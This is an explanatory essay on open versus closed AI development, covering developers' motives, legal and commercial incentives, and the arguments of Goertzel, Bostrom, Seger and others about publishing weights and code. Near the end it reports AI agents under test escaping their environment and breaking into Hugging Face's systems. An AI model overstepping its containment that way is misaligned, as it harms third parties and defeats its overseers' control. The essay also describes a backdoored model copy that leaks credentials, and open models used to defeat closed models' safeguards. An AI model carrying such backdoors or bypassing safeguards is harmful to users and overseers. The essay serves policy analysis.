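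Details that a project publishes can be used against it in court. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model listed each source of training data and its share of the total. One source was Books3, a collection of pirated books. Three authors sued Meta that July and used the paper as evidence. Eleven days after they filed, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta had probably written most of that paper before the lawsuit, so the suit may not have caused the change, but authors and artists had already brought similar cases against other AI companies.

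The judge largely ruled for Meta in June 2025, but three months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The risk of paying that much gives a company good reason to keep its data sources private, however safe its model is.

If companies keep code private because of legal risk, they should be willing to release a model's weights but not its training data or the code that processed it. Most open-weight releases fit this pattern. But copyright risk doesn't explain why a company would hide the number of weights in its model.

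### National security

Governments might press developers to keep advanced models away from rival states, and developers might do so without being asked. The Biden administration asked AI companies in 2023 to secure their model weights, as Björkegren notes, but that request concerned weights the companies had chosen not to release. A January 2025 export rule would have restricted the transfer of the most powerful closed models' weights, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on them instead of on Chinese ones.

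American policy has therefore given companies little reason to keep their code private and some reason to publish it. The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues doesn't suggest that military secrecy is the reason either. It found military connections at only 9 of the 72 projects, mostly through funding for basic research. Six of the nine were at universities, the type of institution most likely to publish code. However, the survey relied on public information, so it could not have found a secret programme.

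### Why some developers release weights

Openness can also be good for business, especially for companies that earn their money from something other than AI models. In his 2024 case for open models, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model. Meta makes its money from advertising, and he wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta depends on Apple's phones to reach its users. He also expected outside developers to improve the models and the tools around them, and the models had been downloaded nearly 350 million times by then. Tan and colleagues make a similar point as a criticism, writing that volunteers contribute software, tests and training techniques while much of the benefit goes to large companies with a weak commitment to openness.

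Tan and colleagues observe that companies that release a model's weights often keep private the later training, connections to other software and user data that make the model useful in practice. Competitors therefore get the current model without the feedback that will improve the next one.

Zuckerberg became more cautious about publishing models in July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". On an earnings call the same day, he told an analyst that some models had also become too large for most people to run, and that Meta wondered whether publishing them would mainly help its competitors. These reasons are all compatible with Meta's choice since then to publish the weights of some models and not others.

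Nvidia's position is simpler, because it sells the chips that almost everyone uses to train and run models. Its Nemotron models come with open weights, training recipes and much of the training data. If other companies build on these models, those companies will probably buy more chips.

Chinese developers have several incentives to publish their models' weights. Alibaba rents out computing power, so people who use its free Qwen models may become customers of its cloud. Businesses abroad that would hesitate to send data to a Chinese service can run the weights on their own machines. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that DeepSeek's real protection was its team. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that talented engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work.

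Recruitment mattered at OpenAI too. In a February 2016 email, according to OpenAI, one of its founders called for an achievement within six to nine months that would make "key talent around the world" take notice. Competition later pushed the company back towards openness. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he said that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not the top priority. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August.

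### What the record says about motives

Leading developers often withhold figures on model size, energy use or data labellers' pay. These figures wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, but they would help a competitor estimate costs or a journalist write an unflattering article. This suggests that fear of misuse isn't the main reason companies keep information private.

A better safety argument for hiding technical details is that architecture and training methods could help a careless developer build a powerful model sooner, which was roughly what worried Sutskever in 2016. This could justify withholding a model's size, or the training code for a model whose weights are already public. OpenAI never published the training code for GPT-2 or gpt-oss, even after it had judged the weights safe enough to release, so misuse of those models can't have been the reason. Either OpenAI feared what others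 would build with the code, or it did not want to help its competitors. The two concerns are hard to separate because competitors are the people who could use the code best.

The order of events at OpenAI gives some support to both sides. OpenAI wanted to become less open before it had revenue. Sutskever's email dates from 2016, and Willison, who compared successive versions of OpenAI's mission statement, found that the 2018 version dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities". OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it announced its for-profit subsidiary. Managers may already have been planning the subsidiary by then, so the order of these two events is weaker evidence than it seems.

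OpenAI's lasting closure began with its first commercial product. When it started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, the first reason it listed for not releasing the model was that selling the technology would help pay for its research. It also said that few people could run so large a model and that an API would let it respond to misuse. Björkegren notes that other observers also linked secrecy to models becoming economically useful.

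Demonstrated danger did not trigger OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to keep their models closed. OpenAI first treated a system as highly capable in biology, under its own safety rules, in July 2025, five years after it had closed GPT-3. Anthropic first applied its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and had never released the weights of a Claude model. Revenue, or the prospect of it, fits the timing better, though a cautious company might well close early because it cannot recall weights once they are out.

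Concerns about danger and lost sales don't fully explain why OpenAI had still not released GPT-3's weights by August 2025. Anyone could download far better models by then, so a release would have added little danger and cost OpenAI few sales. Legal risk is one possible reason, because the training data included two collections of books whose contents the company has never disclosed. OpenAI may also have had no reason to make the effort.

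Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, so fear of catastrophe is unlikely to explain why the company kept Mistral Medium 3 closed. An obvious explanation is that it wants to sell the model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had no product or customers, but in 2018 it decided to keep most of its new research private by default because it feared that its results could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Worry about safety can therefore be enough to close a project, but it doesn't always have that effect. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that three of the four projects based purely at nonprofits engaged with safety, compared with 19 of 42 at companies, yet nonprofits were more likely to publish code. One of the three was OpenCog, whose founder, Ben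 Goertzel, thinks openness is safer. Four projects are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that people who take the risk seriously disagree about whether to keep their work private.

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, fits neither category neatly. It has published no code or weights, and it initially planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its secrecy is consistent with what Sutskever wrote in 2016, but its investors have put in billions of dollars and presumably expect a return.

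Björkegren tested whether investors respond differently to open and closed models. He examined 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 with open weights and 24 closed, and measured how US government bond yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. Many of these periods overlap, so he estimated a separate effect for each day around each type of release, assumed that overlapping effects add together, and summed the daily effects. Fifteen trading days after release, yields on 30-year bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below their trend for closed models and 0.11 to 0.15 points above it for open ones. A model's licence, open or closed, explained the movements better than its performance, its distance from the best model of the day, or its country of origin.

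The result suggests that investors see openness as economically important, but it is weak evidence about why companies choose to stay closed. Björkegren's sample is small, and he has to assume that release dates did not coincide with other news that moves bonds. In some of his checks, the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the trend. Bond yields could also move for reasons that have little to do with developers' profits, such as expectations about growth or borrowing. Share prices would reflect those profits more directly. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the figures are too noisy to rely on.

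The case for a commercial motive is strongest with training code, model sizes and delayed papers, because companies withhold these even when the misuse risk is slight or they have already released the weights. For training data, legal risk is at least as good an explanation. The motive for withholding the weights of the strongest models is much harder to judge, because keeping them private both protects sales and prevents people from removing the safeguards.

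## The case for publishing AGI code and models

Some AGI researchers think that developing AGI privately is more dangerous than developing it openly. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gave several of the reasons that advocates still use. Goertzel and Pitt both worked on OpenCog, so they were defending their own practice. They doubted that anyone could guarantee an AGI would act for human benefit, but they wanted to improve the odds. They believed "intuitively" that open development was probably better for this, but said they were not arguing the point rigorously.

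Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) were much more confident in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. They concluded that the benefits of publishing generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) outweigh the risks. They thought this was true of both models like those of 2024 and a future AGI, though they called discussion of AGI "highly speculative". By "open source" they generally mean that the developer releases the datasets along with the model, so their conclusions don't automatically apply when a developer releases only the weights.

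Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University held a meeting on openness and AI safety in November 2024. In a report published in June 2025, the participants concluded that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can examine systems and build their own safeguards. They also listed gaps, including weak defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material that AI agents read.

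### Many reviewers find faults that the staff miss

Goertzel and Pitt borrowed a rule from ordinary software, Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond named it after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. He meant that if enough people read and test a program, each problem will be obvious to somebody. For AGI, the argument goes like this:

1. Any complex system has faults, and the people who built it will overlook some of them because they share the same assumptions.
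2. If a project publishes its system, many people with other backgrounds can examine it.
3. Enough of them will do so, and the project will fix the faults they report.
4. Therefore, publishing a system makes it safer.

Goertzel and Pitt applied the case for publishing to an AGI's design as well as its code. Outside theorists can find flaws in a design only if they can see it. Even with a sound theory of how to make an AGI friendly, programmers still have to build a system that conforms to it. Reviewers of a project like OpenCog would therefore need its source code, design documents and stored knowledge.

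Reviewers need a trained model's weights and inference code to find bad behaviour, and usually its training code and data to explain it. Eiras and colleagues point out that researchers have searched large public training datasets for toxic content, which nobody could do with the weights alone. Reviewers also need the developer's safety tests to find out what those tests missed. Eiras and colleagues examined 45 language models released between 2019 and 2024 and found that developers often published the weights but seldom the code and data for their safety tests.

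Linus's law also applies less well to weights than to code. Someone who finds a bug in Linux can point to the faulty lines and propose a correction, but someone who finds that a language model gives dangerous medical advice can't point to a faulty weight. They can fine-tune their own copy, but the developer has to change the training to improve the next model. Even then, people who downloaded the old weights may keep using them, and Eiras and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of open models.

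One objection is that publishing code may not attract the "enough eyeballs" that Linus's law requires. Many of the AGI projects on GCRI's lists are tiny, and a one-person project's code could stay on GitHub for years without any competent outsider reading it. A large model attracts more attention, but reviewers need expensive hardware to run it.

Advocates can reply that publication at least makes review possible, including years later, when someone has a new reason to look. Funders can also pay people to review open systems. This is a fair reply for models that thousands of businesses use, since those businesses have their own reasons to look for faults. It does little for an obscure project, where the claim that enough people will look is the weakest part of the argument. The record of how often outsiders have found faults is mixed.

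### Reviewers who need no permission

A company that lets outsiders examine its system privately can also refuse them. The argument for independence starts from that:

1. A developer that controls access can choose friendly reviewers, limit what they test or publish, and cut off those who embarrass it.
2. Reviewers who know this may soften their findings, and the public has no way to tell whether they did.
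3. Someone who has already downloaded a system needs no permission to test it and cannot lose access.
4. Therefore, publishing a system allows a kind of review that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

Linus's law relies on many reviewers, but for this argument one determined critic with a copy of the model could be enough, provided that other people can repeat the test.

Eiras and colleagues value that people can scrutinise open models and datasets "without needing to seek approval from a central decision-maker". They contrast this with APIs, which may hide the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. Researchers use those probabilities to see how close a model came to giving a different answer.

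In *Good News on AI* (2017), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who has written on AI ethics, warned that it would be a disaster for everyone else if technical elites developed AI with no oversight and no duty to disclose what they were doing. Goertzel and Pitt likewise distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if their members are "genuine saints".

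Published weights support this argument better than they support Linus's law. A reviewer with a copy can repeat a test for others even after the company retires the model. The licence matters too, because it could forbid some kinds of research or commercial use.

But a reviewer can independently check only what the developer has released. The developer could publish a well-behaved small model, let critics test it freely, and keep a larger one private. The reviewer would still depend on the developer for the training data, the safety procedures and the records of how staff followed them.

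### Keeping a few companies from holding decisive power

Goertzel has given political reasons for openness as well as technical ones. Speaking to Big Think, he praised the researchers at Google, Baidu, Facebook and Microsoft and said many had good motives. But he doubted whether a company whose main aim is shareholder value would do what was best for humanity if it created a human-level AI. He thought an AI that the whole human race owned and could develop was more likely to benefit humanity. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), he complained that most AI development took place under the military or under large companies focused on advertising and marketing. He founded SingularityNET, a decentralised AI project, partly to create an alternative.

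Eiras and colleagues developed a more careful version of this argument for AGI. It depends on what they call technical alignment, which means that a system behaves in line with the intentions, values and safety requirements of its creators and providers. A technically aligned AGI could still do great harm, because those people may want something that is bad for everyone else. The argument can be put as follows:

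1. A technically aligned AGI would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power.
2. If one company or government kept such a system to itself, existing checks on that power would fail.
3. If the system were public, regulators, consumers and rival organisations could use it to defend their own interests.
4. Therefore, publishing it would help to preserve the balance of power.

To support the claim that companies may misuse power, Eiras and colleagues cite accusations that cigarette, drug and social media companies put profit ahead of their customers' health. They think oversight would be especially hard if a company never announced that it had an AGI.

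The main alternative to open development is to let a small, trustworthy group do the work. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) reported that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for heavy regulation and perhaps for restricting advanced AI development to a few government-approved researchers. Goertzel and Pitt had already doubted that such a group could keep control, because someone could subvert its leaders, an outside power could take the work by force, or a member could defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. They thought nobody should put much trust in a group's belief that it was immune to these risks.

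Goertzel and Pitt also imagined many AGIs keeping each other in check. If one began to behave badly, the others could correct it, since they would have similar ethics. This would work better if the AGIs could inspect each other's thoughts, which is easier when they store knowledge as explicit statements, as OpenCog partly does. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that the arrangement could fail if one AGI suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest and its values changed at the same time.

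To spread power in this way, developers would have to publish the weights and inference code of their strongest models. If the public gets a model a year behind the company's own, the balance of power depends on how much advantage that year gives the company. Open weights also help people use a model more than they help them build its successor, which would also require the training code, the data and the computing power. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they call even open models "undemocratic" at present, because a handful of companies make the key decisions about what goes into them.

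The claim that many holders of AGI could keep each other in check is also open to doubt, because it assumes that defending against a misused AGI is about as easy as misusing one. A regulator with its own copy might well catch a company manipulating a market, but a copy would help less against a small group that needed only one successful attack. It is also unclear whether publication would reduce competition between developers, since it would give each of them access to the others' work.

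### Early warning and more safety researchers

Publication might also help people learn how to make an AGI safe before anyone builds one:

1. Some of the problems that would make an AGI dangerous will appear earlier, in weaker systems.
2. Companies have strong incentives to make systems more capable, while academic researchers have concentrated more on evaluating limits and risks.
3. Those researchers can study a system in depth only if they have access to it.
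4. Therefore, publishing systems along the way will reveal problems sooner and bring more people into solving them.

Eiras and colleagues reason similarly. They expect open development to make the group of people working on alignment larger and more diverse, and they hope that early warnings will delay the creation of unaligned AGI. They also suggest using open AGI systems to detect misuse of closed ones, but they don't explain how this would work when the closed system is hidden.

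They offer some evidence that open models help with research of this kind. One of their examples is Direct Preference Optimisation, a method for training a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual approach trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its scores to train the main model. The newer method trains the main model directly on the choices, which is simpler and takes less computation. Researchers working with open models also found that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model safer or remove its safeguards.

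Goertzel and Pitt had a different reason for starting early. They reasoned that the same AGI design would lead to slower progress in 2012 than ten or twenty years later, because computers and programming tools would keep improving. Starting early would give ethical theory time to keep up, and at that point they saw no danger of practical work outrunning it. Much of the better hardware they hoped to get ahead of has since arrived, so their advice is harder to follow now. A closed project could also have followed their advice to start early.

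Researchers who want to trace when a bad tendency arose in a model need its checkpoints and training data as well as its weights. Eiras and colleagues recommend that developers release both, along with training logs, training code and safety tests. They cite Pythia, whose developers published the training data, as a model that has already helped researchers study how language models memorise text.

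The warning also has to come early enough. If the strongest models are closed, a company could privately encounter a new danger before outsiders had a comparable system to examine. Eiras and colleagues found that the most open models in their comparison, such as Pythia and T5, performed worst. The comparison is a little unfair, because both were older and smaller than the leading models, but research on such models may miss problems that appear only in larger ones. Even a timely warning is of little use unless someone can act on it, which depends on a developer's safety procedures or on a government.

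### Attackers can read the same code

Publishing AGI code and models makes them available to criminals and hostile states as well as to reviewers. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged the danger that a terrorist group would "fork" an open AGI project, meaning that it would copy the code and develop it separately. They replied that terrorists make little use of what is already public about many dangerous technologies. They thought this was because people who join terrorist groups can seldom turn published research into working systems. They admitted that nobody could say how much protection this gives.

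That reply fit OpenCog in 2012 better than it fits a trained model in 2026. A group that copied OpenCog's code would still have had to finish building an AGI, which OpenCog's own developers had not managed. A capable model already works when a group downloads it, and it may supply some of the skills the group lacks.

Eiras and colleagues made two arguments that still have some merit. The first is that lack of information isn't the main obstacle to making biological or nuclear weapons, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment that governments control. The second is that keeping a model closed gives limited protection, since users can bypass closed models' safeguards and an early customer of Mistral leaked one of the company's models.

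Later evidence has weakened their argument about hacking. They wrote that there was no evidence that AI could discover new, exploitable software flaws, but in November 2024 Google reported that one of its AI systems had found such a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. If open models can do this too, the argument holds only if defenders use them faster or better than attackers do.

### If nobody can control an AGI

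The arguments for openness may not matter if an AGI would escape anyone's control, and Goertzel doesn't claim that openness would prevent this. In *The biggest A.I. risks*, he said it would be "insane to think" that people could rigorously control something far more intelligent than themselves. He hoped that humans could raise a young AGI with compassion and teach it human values, much as they raise a child.

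Eiras and colleagues concede that the difference between open and closed development would start to disappear if AGI arrived before technical alignment was solved, because they don't believe anyone could contain an uncontrollable system. They think openness is valuable mainly before that point, because it improves the chances of solving alignment in time.

A critic can accept this and still object that publication gives more groups the chance to make a fatal mistake. Suppose a single closed project had a 2% chance of building an AGI that escaped control. If ten groups each independently had the same chance, the risk that at least one would build such an AGI would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Openness would have to cut each group's risk to about 0.2% to bring the total back to 2%.

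The comparison is less unfavourable to openness if several projects would continue under secrecy anyway, as Goertzel and Pitt expected. They thought that trying to ban AGI research would push it towards countries less concerned with ethics. They also noted that the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had helped to found OpenCog but by 2012 preferred closed development.

They also described a scenario where openness could help the wrong side. One team would build an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to police the world and hold back more dangerous AI until people understood it better. A second team would hurry to build an AGI that could rapidly improve itself, and both teams might start from the same public code.

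## The case for closed development

Advocates of closed AGI development usually argue that a project should withhold whatever would let outsiders build or run a dangerous system, at least once such systems are near, but can go on publishing much of the rest. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described the question as which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about it, and that many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

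Bostrom gave the most detailed answer in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He wrote it when the leading companies still published most of their research, and he called his conclusions tentative.

### What Bostrom would keep open

Bostrom distinguished several things a project can be open about and judged them separately. The table gives his view of the long term.

| What the project shares | Bostrom's view | Main reason |
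|---|---|---|
| Source code | Doubtful near the end of the race, less so earlier | Rivals catch up with the leader, who then can't slow down |
| Science (algorithms and ideas) | As for source code | As for source code |
| Data | Much like source code | Sharing can also breach privacy, though many datasets help with only one application |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Outsiders can use them and contribute their own work |
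| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |

In the short term, Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness. Once somebody has written a program, other people can use it at almost no extra cost, so publishing it spreads the benefits. Over several years the effect is harder to predict, because companies may invest less in research they cannot profit from. Bostrom guessed that a laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress. He thought a law or social norm pushing all laboratories to be more open could either speed it up or slow it down.

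For the long term, he considered two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

Bostrom worried about openness in code and science mainly because of the control problem. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead when someone is about to build a superintelligent AI. Suppose the leading team then needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system. A team two years ahead can wait and still be ahead, but a team one month ahead may be overtaken by someone less careful if it waits. A close race also rules out safety measures that make a system less effective. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He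 and two colleagues had already studied such a race in a formal model.

Bostrom thought openness would help somewhat with the political problem by making it less likely that a small group will take all the benefits. But he doubted that many AGIs would keep each other in check, as Goertzel and Pitt had hoped. AIs built from the same public code might share the same flaw. Some technologies may also favour attackers so strongly that every additional owner makes a disaster more likely. He imagined a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and extremely expensive to defend against.

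Bostrom's verdict also depends on how much weight future generations get. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive now has a strong reason to want advanced AI soon, and openness may bring it sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care much more about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. On that view, he thought a closer race was probably bad on balance.

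Since the danger comes late, a project could publish its work at first and close later, roughly as OpenAI did. Bostrom thought this might capture the early benefits of openness, because anything published early would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. But a project that can close whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share AGI with everyone, and that promise is one of the main reasons to want openness.

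### A published model cannot be recalled

A project can't take back a model once it has published it, so even a project with no rivals would have a reason to hesitate. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) emphasize this point in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They call a model open source if its weights and architecture are public, so their argument applies to any model with open weights.

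A company can monitor, repair or withdraw a model on its own servers, but not copies that others have downloaded. An open model's safeguards are also often easy to remove (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

If the developer publishes a repaired version, people may not switch to it. Seger and colleagues explain that updates to ordinary software usually make it work better, which gives users a reason to install them. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version.

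Publishing a trained model also saves attackers most of the expense, because they only have to pay to run it. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the largest Llama 2 model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only 0.2 to 6 cents per 750-word prompt to run. Large-scale use would still be expensive, but they pointed out that an attacker might need only a few good answers.

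Someone can also alter a published model and pass it on. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When triggered, the altered model leaked a software project's credentials. The same article covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users confirm that a file matches the original. Signatures protect users who check them from tampered copies, but they don't stop people from altering a model for their own use.

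Supporters of open weights accept much of this. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and the Trump administration considered acting against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response.

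Anthropic agrees with them about prohibition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote three days later that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks open models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers can hardly monitor them or apply guardrails, and cannot withdraw them. But he wants the same tests for open and closed models before release, to show whether each model is dangerous. Anthropic sells only closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, though its own models would also have to pass the tests.

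### How much danger one more release adds

An irreversible release matters less if it gives attackers nothing new. Seger and colleagues use the term "counterfactual possession" for the likelihood that someone would get the same knowledge without the publication. If ten similar models are already online, an eleventh adds little risk, even if all eleven are dangerous.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers deliberately made a version of the model as dangerous as possible and compared it with open models that anyone could already download. They found that their version was, at most, slightly more capable in biology.

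This is a good defence of models that trail the best open ones, but it is less convincing for a model that sets a new record among open models, because nobody could previously download its equal. An attacker might still have misused a similar closed model through an API. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that is right, a closed model with similar skills has usually been available for some months before a record-setting open model is released, so the open model mainly frees attackers from filters, monitoring and account bans.

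Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model made a given attack 5% more likely to succeed than the model before it. No single release would look alarming, but after 20 releases the attack would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65). A developer who compared each model only with the previous one would miss the cumulative increase.

The American think tank CNAS (2026) recommends judging Chinese AI systems by what they can do as well as by how far they lag behind. Seger and colleagues similarly wrote about "highly capable" models and avoided the word "frontier", because a model can still be dangerous after the frontier has moved past it.

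### Why Seger and colleagues reject the comparison with software

Open-source software has a good reputation for security, and the signatories of the 2026 letter expect open models to earn one in the same way. Seger and colleagues think the comparison fails. They rely on a framework by AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe for judging whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more.

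Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers learn little, because they could probably have found the flaw themselves. Programmers can usually write a patch that removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users.

A trained model differs at each step:

- Access to the weights teaches attackers much more than they could learn from outside.
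- Researchers need a lot of time and money to find a solution, partly because nobody fully understands how these models work internally.
- The solution is often incomplete. A model may have learned a bias from its training data that nobody can entirely remove, and language models have trouble telling malicious instructions from ordinary ones.
- The developer can't make people who have built products on the model adopt the solution.

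Seger and colleagues admit that many users of ordinary software also fail to install updates. They call their conclusion tentative because the balance depends on the model, its use and which parts the developer releases. The comparison with software still supports open models less than the letter's signatories suggest, because flaws in a model are often much easier to find than to fix.

Their best reply is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need something comparable, for example to detect and respond to computer break-ins. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more, and his main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but defending against it would take years even in the best case. Both sides could be right about their own examples, because a company can repair a faulty program in days if it finds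 the fault first, while vaccinating a population takes much longer.

The companies that keep their best models closed disagree about open release. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise" (quoted in Björkegren). In July 2026, OpenAI and Google, which both offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), signed the letter in support of open weights, but Anthropic did not.

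### Research that anyone can take up

According to GCRI's surveys, publishing a project's code makes AGI development harder to govern, because anyone anywhere can then continue the research. A government could shut down a university project, for example, but still have no power over people abroad who had copied its code.

Bostrom's notes include a small model of how much published ideas help small groups. Suppose an AGI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds that idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a team of *n* people finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*). The team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find all *k* ideas.

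Suppose each researcher finds any given missing idea at a rate of 0.001 per year, and compare a team of 100 with a lone researcher over five years. If three ideas are missing and everyone works in secret, the team is about 490,000 times as likely to succeed. If two of the three are already public, it is only about 79 times as likely. Publication therefore brings many more small groups into contention, and a regulator would have to find them all.

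Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic. Its most important omission for present-day AI is computing power. A lone researcher with every idea and all the training code would still need an enormous number of chips to train a leading model. Bostrom recognised that if hardware is the bottleneck, openness could shift influence towards governments and large companies, which already have money and computers. He also thought governments could control computing power to some extent.

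Published weights are a more serious problem for governments than published training code, because running or adapting a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to stop misuse, because the criminals who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

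Closed development does not solve this problem either. Amodei himself writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. Bostrom thought openness about capabilities would help a government see when and where to intervene, while openness about code would make it harder for a government to take over the work. A project could disclose its capabilities and still withhold its code.

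### When closed systems fail

According to the 2026 letter, closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories give no examples, but examples exist for each claim.

Restricted weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model and a Mistral model did. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent, since a person can easily copy the files without leaving a trace. A leak is as irreversible as a release, so closed development reduces the risk only if the developer also has good security.

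People regularly get around closed models' safeguards against misuse. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used open models to find inputs that also defeated the safeguards of closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude. The result weakens the case for both closed and open development, because the closed models were vulnerable and researchers found the weakness using models that other developers had published.

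The third claim concerns failures that outsiders cannot see. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Keeping the models private had not protected Hugging Face, and OpenAI was slow to learn of its own failure. According to its incident report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

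Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes technology executive Philip Rathle as saying that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to closed ones that were capable enough. But OpenAI could act to contain its agents once it knew about them, which it could not have done if strangers had been running copies on their own machines.

Bostrom had already given a reason to expect hidden failures, arguing that people can deceive themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders could correct that bias. He acknowledged that an unusually altruistic and careful group might do better without outsiders, but warned that most groups will believe they are such a group. He therefore supported partial openness, with outsiders contributing to a project's safety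 work and supervising its plans. Seger and colleagues likewise proposed alternatives to full release, including private access for researchers and auditors.

### The level at which the balance changes

Most people in this debate would publish a weak model, and the closed side would withhold a sufficiently dangerous one. They disagree about where to draw the line and whether it should depend on the model's own capabilities or those of other models.

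| Who | When to withhold code or weights |
|---|---|
| Bostrom (2017) | Near the arrival of AI advanced enough for the control problem to become critical; he named no test for recognising this |
| Seger and colleagues (2023) | When a model could contribute to "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions" |
| Amodei (2026) | No fixed level; tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks should decide, for open and closed models |
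| Signatories of the 2026 letter | No level given; protections should respond to demonstrated harms |
| Eiras and colleagues (2024) | Not even at AGI, though they think openness matters much less if nobody can control the system |

Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 were arguably still below their line, but advised developers to assume that the next generation could cross it. They cited Anthropic's warning that AI could significantly help people misuse biology within two or three years. Anthropic adopted its stricter protections within that period, in May 2025, but it did so as a precaution, which is weaker evidence of danger than a demonstrated ability to help make a weapon. Björkegren cites a poll in which AI experts were split even on banning future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

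*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, a middle course in which a developer shares a model more widely the safer it has been shown to be. DeepSeek, which built its reputation on open weights, adopted a version of this in December 2026 (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). The policy has three levels, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over autonomous systems.

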